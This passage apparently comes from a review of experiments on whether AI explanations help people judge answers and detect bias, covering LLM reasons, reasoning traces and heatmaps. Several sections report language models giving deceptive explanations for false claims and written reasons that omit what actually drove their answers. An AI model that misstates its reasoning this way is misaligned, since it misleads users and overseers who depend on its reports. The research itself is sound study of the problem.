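Pafla and colleagues also found that participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make fewer correct judgements (correlation −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). But participants gave these ratings after judging the answers, so spotting wrong answers may have led them to trust the AI less and rate its explanations as less helpful, rather than high ratings leading them to miss errors.

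Whether suspicion helps also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Participants already accepted nearly all the right answers, so most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones, and more suspicion could only help. If the AI were right 95% of the time, there would be far fewer errors to catch, and the same suspicion could lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

The highlights may not have helped because the passages were only 125 to 175 words long, so people could find the relevant sentence almost as quickly without them. This fits the cost-benefit account, and the researchers suggest that highlights might be more useful in longer texts.

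### What the combined results show

Any one of these experiments could miss a small benefit, so researchers have also combined results from many studies. The useful comparison is between how people perform when they get the same advice with and without an explanation.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, compared AI advice with and without explanations. According to Pafla and colleagues, the meta-analysis found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and no significant improvement from adding explanations. The difference between explained and unexplained advice can be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

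*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) also found that people performed better with an AI that explained itself, but that the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. A larger meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), describes the evidence as inconsistent, with some studies finding improvements and others finding negligible or harmful effects. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) is among those that found an improvement.

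*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with having the person and the AI judge each case independently, then combining their judgements by a fixed procedure. The analysis covered 16 kinds of explained advice from earlier experiments, with 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. Combining independent judgements was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations brought no improvement over the AI's advice alone, while combining independent judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

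The procedure did worse than explained advice in some comparisons from Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, little better than guessing, so they did better by following the AI.

These results give someone who wants to confirm an AI's suggestion a reason to form their own judgement before seeing it. If they read the AI's answer and reasons first, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the AI may have influenced them.

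The recent analyses are less independent than they seem, because *Beyond AI advice* and Guo and colleagues' reanalysis both include Bansal and colleagues' experiments and the hotel-review experiment. Much of what researchers concluded in 2025 and 2026 therefore rests on how people behaved when using much older AI systems.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI. They could explore several kinds of explanation on a dashboard or by asking questions in a chat. For example, they could see which facts mattered most, or change an applicant's details and see how the prediction changed.

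People overrelied on the AI with both the dashboard and the chat, and more so when a language model ran the chat. He et al. suggest that the illusion of understanding described earlier caused this overreliance. The result also fits the verifiability argument, because the explanations all describe how the model treats an applicant's details, and a person could study all of them without learning whether the applicant will repay the loan.

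An explanation's accuracy can matter even when people can't use it to check the answer. *Imperfections of XAI*, an experiment with 136 participants, found that incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it.

### Does reading an explanation replace checking?

People have limited time for each decision, so time spent on the explanation may leave less time for the case itself. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) observed this with eye-tracking glasses in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Their participants were 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a German hospital.

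The participants used a program that suggested changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when the forecast showed too many staff. They accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The order of the two sets varied between participants.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
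| Share of viewing time on the suggestions and any explanations (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both changes in viewing time were statistically significant, but the differences in acceptance and confidence were not. Participants spent an average of about 162 seconds looking at the suggestions, rule violations and shift plan in each version, so the explanations seem to have shifted their attention rather than increased it.

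Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking. In their view, participants took a reason as reassurance and didn't evaluate it as evidence. They compare this to research on placebic explanations, which increase trust regardless of their content.

This reading is plausible, but the eye-tracking data are also consistent with a more favourable one. A planner who learns that a change is meant to reduce overstaffing knows which shift to look at and can count the staff on it. They would then need less time with the rest of the plan, and their check might be just as good. A longer look isn't necessarily a better check, since a planner who doesn't know the purpose of a change may spend much of that time searching for it.

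Whether the favourable reading is right depends partly on what the reasons left out. The program explained each change by naming the problem it reduced most. A planner can verify overstaffing from the plan and the forecast, so in this respect the explanation resembles the path through the maze. But a change can reduce overstaffing and still be a bad idea, for instance because it takes a shift from a nurse who had asked to work that day. Participants said they wanted a person to review the plan because colleagues have many such wishes. A planner who checked only the stated reason could confirm it and still miss a good reason to reject the change.

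The unchanged acceptance rate doesn't show which of the two readings is right. Explanations could have led planners to accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones, or the reverse, without changing the total. The study reports how many suggestions planners accepted but not whether they were right to accept them, so it can't show overreliance.

With only 16 people, the experiment could also easily have missed an average change of half a suggestion in either direction. Three participants did not notice the explanations, which would have weakened any effect. Most of those who engaged with them found them useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice, but the group as a whole accepted almost the same number of suggestions.

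To find out whether planners read explanations instead of checking the shift plan, researchers could include some suggestions that experts had already judged bad, each with a true but incomplete reason. Suppose planners looked at the plan less when they had explanations. If they accepted more of the bad suggestions, the explanations would have replaced a useful check. If they caught just as many, the explanations would have made checking more efficient.

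## Can readers tell when a language model's written reasons are misleading?

A written reason makes claims that a reader can check, unlike a highlighted word. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to argue for and against the true statement that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Arguing against it, ChatGPT said that more than one spacecraft must have visited because people had discussed further missions, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A reader who knows nothing about Neptune could find both mistakes.

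From the same Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT also produced a sound argument that the statement was true. Language models can argue fluently for either answer, and the argument for the wrong one often has no flaws as obvious as these. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT justify 12 wrong answers, and nine of the explanations contained no contradictions.

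A language model's written reasons are misleading if they don't support its answer, either because a stated fact is false or because the answer doesn't follow from the facts. Readers can sometimes detect this from the text, their own knowledge or a source. The reasons are also misleading if they aren't what led the model to its answer. Readers can rarely detect this from the text alone, because a model can give a sound argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

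### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues tested how written reasons affect people's reliance on a language model. They count any supporting details for an answer as an explanation, even if the details don't describe how the model reached that answer. 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers prepared the responses with ChatGPT and took the source links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

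Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. They could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and nobody told them whether an answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
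|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones even when they saw no reasons, because the researchers chose only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers (11 points, compared with less than 5), so the explanations may have helped readers somewhat to tell them apart. But participants rated how well the response justified its answer almost the same in both cases, at 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Sources on their own worked better, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones.

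Sources alone may not be the best choice, however, because Theta was wrong far more often than a good model would be. Adding an explanation to the sources made participants 6.5 points more accurate when Theta was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those effects held for other models, the explanation would improve readers' overall accuracy with any model that was right more than about 57% of the time. Readers would improve because they followed the model more often, but they would also miss more of its errors than with sources alone.

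### Contradictions and unopened links

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

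Nineteen participants noticed the contradictions and mentioned them when describing how they had decided. But about seven in ten readers still gave an answer that the explanation's own facts refuted. The contradictions may not account for the whole difference in agreement, because they arose by chance in three questions whose wrong answers people may have found less believable anyway.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect more careful participants being more likely to open links.

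The links were real, and their content was mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant sources would presumably help less and might still reassure people. Several participants wrote that sources made Theta's answers seem more credible. Sources increased confidence in wrong answers too, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when there was no explanation.

People may also check sources more when someone is watching. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people talked through their reasoning while questioning ChatGPT, and they checked sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the experiment. In 13 cases ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and participants still ended up agreeing with it in nine.

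### What readers asked next

After each response, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta, although they received no reply. When the responses included no sources, participants wrote a question after 71.4% of right answers without an explanation and 28.2% of those with one. For wrong answers, the figures were 65.3% and 27.6%. The explanations therefore satisfied people's curiosity about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong.

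Kim and colleagues sorted 200 of these questions by type, with some falling into more than one category:

- 61% were about related content, such as which NASA mission had taken a moon jellyfish into space.
- 17.5% requested sources.
- 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement.
- 5.5% asked for an explanation of the answer.
- 3.5% asked how Theta had arrived at its answer.

These questions are indirect evidence of motive. Many participants seem to have wanted to learn more about the subject, while those who asked for sources probably wanted to verify the answer. Participants were also more likely to write a question when they disagreed with Theta (56.6%) than when they agreed (33.4%), which fits what laypeople said in the *EUCA* interviews. But 44% of the follow-up questions came after responses with neither an explanation nor sources, so some people were just asking for the missing explanation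 or sources.

Few participants asked what had led Theta to its answer. This is understandable for trivia, since a reader who wants to know whether lungs contain more water than skin has little reason to care how the model decided.

### Convincing reasons for false claims

Explanations can save time while making errors harder to catch. In a 2023 experiment, Si and colleagues asked people to judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each group had 16 participants. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

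| What participants saw | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Overall, people were almost as accurate with the passages (73%) as with the explanations (74%), and those with explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that nothing in the wrong ones made them pause.

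At these rates, readers make more correct judgements with explanations than with passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. The advantage of explanations grows as models become more accurate, but readers don't necessarily get better at finding the remaining errors. Showing both the passages and the explanation reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone.

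*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a wrong explanation from that of a wrong verdict. The researchers had 589 people rate the truth of news headlines from 1 to 5, see an AI's feedback, and rate them again. Some saw only a verdict ("This is false"), and others also saw a reason. GPT-3, the most advanced language model available when they ran the experiment, generated the reasons by completing the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" for each headline. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports the wrong verdict.

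| Effect of deceptive feedback on belief | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations added an effect a little under half as large as the verdict's own. The statistical model appears to compare wrong feedback with right feedback, so the figures for the verdict probably combine the harm of being misled with the loss of good advice.

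The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect the scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point, but down by three. If people's first ratings mostly leaned toward the correct answer, honest explanations had less room to change them.

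### When the reasoning doesn't support the verdict

Danry and colleagues also examined whether logical flaws made deceptive explanations less convincing. They counted an explanation as logically valid if its being true would guarantee that the verdict was right. Suppose a headline reports that a city has banned cars. "This is false because the city has never banned any vehicle" is valid, even if the city did ban cars. "This is false because many residents own cars" is invalid even if true, since residents could still own cars after a ban.

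Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, people who noticed that an argument against the headline was invalid should have believed the headline more. Average belief was instead 0.31 points lower with invalid arguments than with valid ones, though this difference was not significant. The study therefore gives only limited support to its authors' suggestion that teaching logic would protect people. Readers also need knowledge or a source to detect false facts in a valid argument, because logic cannot expose them.

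Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. The researchers did not test what participants knew, so this may show overconfidence rather than a failure of real expertise.

Newer models can also argue effectively for false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to one of several leading models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower average belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory.

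Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments in favor. But these conversations were designed to persuade, and people who ask a model to justify an answer may read its reasons more critically.

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways an AI can explain its judgment of whether a claim is misinformation, by the claim's wording or by its social context, such as who had shared it. In one of the paper's examples, a statement about the pandemic is labelled misleading in the wording explanation because its language is emotional, but true in the social explanation because trusted health forums have shared it widely.

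In two online experiments with claims about COVID-19 and politics, people detected misinformation better when the two explanations they saw agreed. In the first experiment, conflicting explanations helped no more than having no explanation. When the explanations conflicted, some participants relied on what they already believed, and others examined the explanations more closely.

Treating agreement between such explanations as confirmation would be risky, because two explanations from the same system can share the same mistake. Both also described clues that often accompany misinformation but don't show that a particular claim is false, since a true statement can be emotional and a false one can spread through trusted forums.

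### Asking readers to find the error

In the experiments so far, participants judged answers or claims, and researchers inferred from their judgements whether an explanation had misled them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Each of 800 online participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasons. The researchers had planted an error in some of the sets of reasons.

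| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Most people noticed a contradiction or an invented detail, but most overlooked a missing step. Some may have filled in the step themselves because it seemed obvious, in which case the omission did them little harm. A false sentence is also easier to spot than the absence of a necessary one.

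AI checkers were also worse at finding missing steps than contradictions. The six models that Park and colleagues tested detected between 30% and 68% of the missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Prompting the checker to look for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

Confident wording also made readers worse at detecting errors. They detected errors 40.5% of the time when the reasons contained phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the model hardly changed.

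Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict about as much as those who had read sound reasoning, while those who noticed one agreed less. Park and colleagues suggest that people examine reasons less closely when they like the conclusion, but the experiment can't establish this, because noticing an error could also have lowered agreement. If Park and colleagues are right, people who read an explanation to confirm their own view would be especially likely to miss its flaws.

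The format of a model's reasoning may also affect how easily people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in six formats of GPT-5's reasoning. With plain step-by-step text, they picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of sound explanations. When the model first laid out a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format overall (26%) than plain steps (22%).

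The comparison is not entirely fair, because for one of the three kinds of question the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats. The sample was also small for comparing six formats. The results suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them find a faulty step. They don't show which format would best help people reject a wrong answer, because all the final answers were correct.

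### Reading a model's reasoning trace

Some users read a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. The study recruited people for their familiarity with such models, so most users probably review traces less often.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces help people judge answers to problems they can't easily solve themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge the model's answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

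| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with no explanation, but left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These results don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

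People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Showing both sides also reduced overreliance in the experiment by Si and colleagues. But each group had only 25 people, so each percentage is based on about 100 judgements and could easily be off by 10 points. The differences between the groups are suggestive at best.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the explanation helpful and 36% when they did not. Based on the paper's figures, about 45% of the answers with helpful explanations were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones. Participants therefore treated an unhelpful explanation as a much stronger sign of a wrong answer than it was.

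Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments after R1 had already given its answers, so they could not have been a record of R1's reasoning. Participants still found them more informative about that reasoning than the text R1 had produced while working on the problem.

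### Do the reasons describe what drove the model?

Many people assume that the reasons a model gives describe how it reached its answer. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people talked through their use of ChatGPT, and nine of them believed its responses were at least partly faithful to how it reached its answers. Some based this on the sources it gave and others on the step-by-step format. Three disagreed, including one who said ChatGPT had been trained to give answers that look like explanations.

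In their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful. A model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, without access to a record of how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the model may explain a different answer from the one it would otherwise have given. A model that tends to agree with its user may also offer reasons the user will like.

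Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons omit an influence by changing the input. For example, they can add a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint but its written reasons don't mention it, the reasons have left out something that affected the answer. A reader who sees only one answer and its reasons can't make this comparison.

Tests have found such failures in both older and newer models. Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), whose title states its finding. The medical model in *Beyond Accuracy*, described earlier, often made claims about a scan that had not affected its answer. A doctor reading a single response could not have known this.

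A result like this covers one model and one test, so it can't show how often explanations in general hide what influenced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that many of the tests are unreliable for language models. A common test is to remove the words an explanation identifies as important and check whether the answer changes. But the answer may change because the altered sentence reads oddly, or because the model would have answered differently on a second attempt. It may also stay the same because the model learned the answer in training. In that case, the unchanged answer may be good evidence that the explanation wrongly credited those words.

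According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of full reasoning traces. A summary could leave out an influence that a faithful trace mentioned, and the omission would probably make the summary read more smoothly.

### Which motives are at risk

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate, but they also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Whether the suggestion or the warning applies depends on why someone is reading the explanation. If a model and a student disagree about a physics problem, a correct derivation can show the student who is right, even if the model recalled the answer and wrote the derivation afterwards. But a derivation with a false step that the student can't spot may persuade them to abandon a right answer.

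Someone who wants to confirm a suggestion has less reason to look for flaws in the argument for it. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants asked fewer follow-up questions when they agreed with the model, including when it was wrong. Checking a source could help if the source contains the relevant fact and checking it takes less effort than working out the answer.

A person who wants to learn from an explanation depends on every claim in it, not only on those that support the answer. An explanation can lead to the right answer through a false fact, as in the correct answers with planted errors in Lim and colleagues' experiment. Missing the error wouldn't harm someone who only wanted the answer, but a learner might remember the false fact.

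People who suspect bias need to know what influenced the model, which they can't learn by checking whether its argument is sound. A model might reject a job applicant because of their age and then give a true and relevant reason, such as a lack of experience. The applicant could verify that reason and still not detect the bias, because a model that wasn't influenced by age could have written the same sentence.

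## Can users detect bias by reading explanations?

People can mean different things by bias in an AI. A woman in the *EUCA* interviews worried that a diabetes model would make more mistakes about her because researchers had mostly studied men. A rejected loan applicant may suspect that the lender approves fewer women than men. An engineer may worry that a model has learned a shortcut, like the hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner used. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions that network as an example of a model relying on a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

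### What people mean by bias

| Meaning of bias | Loan example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model works poorly for one group | Among people who would repay, it rejects more women than men | Each group's error rate, which requires knowing who would have repaid |
| The model gives protected groups unequal outcomes | It approves 60% of men and 40% of women | Each group's approval rate |
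| The model relies on a spurious feature | It favours forms that came from a particular scanner | The effect of changing that feature |

A protected group is one that the law shields from discrimination, for example on grounds of sex or race. A model can be biased against such a group by one measure and not by another. Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a loan would repay it. A lender who approved exactly those applicants would make no errors about either group, but would approve women at only two-thirds of the rate for men. US guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of discrimination, and *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to loans. To pass it, this lender would have to reject some men who would repay or approve some women who wouldn't.

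### One loan decision, and a proxy for gender

A lending model might add up points and approve anyone with a total above zero. Suppose it rejects a woman, and its explanation lists +2 for a steady job, −1 for the size of the loan and −2 for her college. Every figure is correct, but the explanation would be the same whether the lender had approved 40% or 60% of the other women, because it contains nothing about them.

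The model gives gender no weight at all, and yet its decisions about 200 applicants look like this:

| Applicants | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Men, all from mixed colleges | 100 | 60 |
| Women from mixed colleges | 50 | 30 |
| Women from women's colleges | 50 | 10 |

The lender approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. College is a proxy for gender and accounts for the whole gap, since men and women from mixed colleges are approved at the same rate. The rejected woman could ask whether the model would have approved her if she were a man, and the truthful answer would be no. Asking whether it would have approved her if she had gone to a mixed college would reveal the bias, but she would think to ask that only if she suspected the college.

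Seeing that a model gives weight to gender wouldn't tell users whether it is biased either. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites research showing that leaving out sensitive information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair decisions. In some real cases, using race or gender has made disadvantaged groups better off.

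To find unequal approval rates, a person has to see the decisions about many other people. Even a fair model that approved half of all men and half of all women would approve more men than women in 38% of batches of five men and five women. An investigator would need about 100 decisions for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 60% and 40% with a conventional statistical test.

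### Spurious features, known and unknown

An engineer checking a model before release can look at explanations of as many predictions as she likes. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this would expose a spurious feature. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images for one category. In one task, networks estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, and only the pre-puberty images carried the tag. The researchers called a network flawed if adding the signal to images from other categories made it classify more than 85% of them as the marked category, and sound if none of the signals had this effect on more than 10%.

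They then tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, measures of how much a prediction depended on concepts that a user had named in advance, and lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

When an X-ray carried the tag, the flawed network's heatmap usually highlighted it. These heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Heatmaps and the concept method were less effective at revealing the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what they were testing for.

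Heatmaps also raised false alarms. In a task on dog breeds, the flawed network's heatmaps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to the ideal, depending on the method. The sound network ignored the tag, but its heatmaps scored between 0.73 and 0.81. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. To simulate this, the researchers compared the flawed and sound networks' explanations of such images, and concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed the flaw. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between the two bone-age networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But a difference doesn't show which network is flawed or why, and an engineer normally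 has only one network to examine.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect spurious features nobody has identified beforehand. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation does this. A good score would show that the explanation contains a clue, but a person would still have to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

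| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept explanation tended to reject the flawed model. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have caused some doubt, but not enough for people to reject it. People who saw influential training images gave every model a median rating of 3, which looks like general caution. But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and warned participants without any explanation rated the flawed model above the sound one.

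The warning is the closest any of these experiments comes to giving people the goal of finding bias. Participants also learned from it what kind of flaw to look for, which someone with only a vague suspicion would not know.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In Sarah Jabbour and colleagues' trial of biased chest X-ray models, described earlier and published in *JAMA* in 2023, the bias was visible in the heatmaps, some of which highlighted bone density instead of the lungs. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without heatmaps. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

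| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they didn't undo the harm.

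Heatmaps add little even when a model isn't deliberately biased. In Ud Din and colleagues' study, the 35 neurosurgeons described earlier graded 82.5% of tumours correctly on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

The trial measured whether clinicians resisted wrong predictions. A clinician could have noticed the odd heatmap and still accepted the diagnosis, or ignored the heatmap and rejected the diagnosis for medical reasons. Researchers have to measure both noticing a bias and acting on it to tell them apart.

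### Noticing gender and missing the college

Goyal and colleagues measured both, with 350 online participants and a loan model like the one in the example. They took real records from a lending website, assigned each borrower a gender, and made women more likely to repay late. They trained one model that could use gender and another that could use only the borrower's university, with women's colleges as the proxy for gender. Each participant first judged five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time.

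All participants saw the applicant's details and the prediction, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each detail had contributed. The next table shows what difference the chart made.

| Effect of the explanation | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the model was fair to both genders (five-point scale) | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points | No significant change |
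| Share of women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men approved | No significant change | No significant change |

People noticed the bias when the explanation chart had a bar for gender, but not when the bar was for a university. In both cases, they approved fewer women than people who saw no explanation did. The drop was larger with the gender bar, even though more people had recognised the unfairness in that case.

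The participants' comments suggest how this happened. Many who saw the gender bar wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and they tended not to reject the women they wrote this about. But others favoured men as the model did, including one who approved a man's loan because the AI rated men as more likely to repay. Some who saw the proxy bar took it as a measure of the college's quality and wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college.

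Participants who saw explanations were also slightly more accurate, by 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the university model. This is partly because the researchers built a link between gender and late repayment into the data, so anyone who copied the model's bias would make more correct predictions. A real lender could face the same conflict between accuracy and fairness if past discrimination had left women with worse records.

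Before a second set of ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They also told some of those in the university groups which colleges were associated with women. Participants who saw explanations then approved 7 to 10 percentage points more women than before. Those in the university groups also rated the model as less fair. People without explanations didn't significantly change their decisions, even when they learned about the colleges and came to see the model as unfair.

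Participants who had both the explanation and the disclosure made decisions no fairer than those of people who had neither. The disclosure therefore seems mainly to have reversed the harm the explanation had done, rather than made the explanation helpful. Practice may also account for some of the change, because no group judged the second set without hearing about the bias.

Some participants were unmoved by the disclosure. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI more in general were also less likely to see the university model as unfair.

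### Fairer decisions or different errors?

Schoeffer and colleagues studied bias in the form of unequal errors. They had 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decide, with the help of an AI's suggestion, whether each biography described a professor or a teacher. One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights from a model that used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights from a model that used only words linked to gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

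The two models gave the same suggestions for all 14 biographies. Both mistook three of the four female professors for teachers, but none of the three male professors. They also mistook three of the four male teachers for professors, but none of the three female teachers. The researchers had picked the biographies to produce this pattern, which matches the errors such models tend to make.

The models' errors on these biographies were equally unfair to men and women, but participants rated the model with job-related highlights 3.5 out of 5 for fairness and the model with gendered highlights 2.5. They were judging the highlighted words, which didn't show how the errors differed between men and women.

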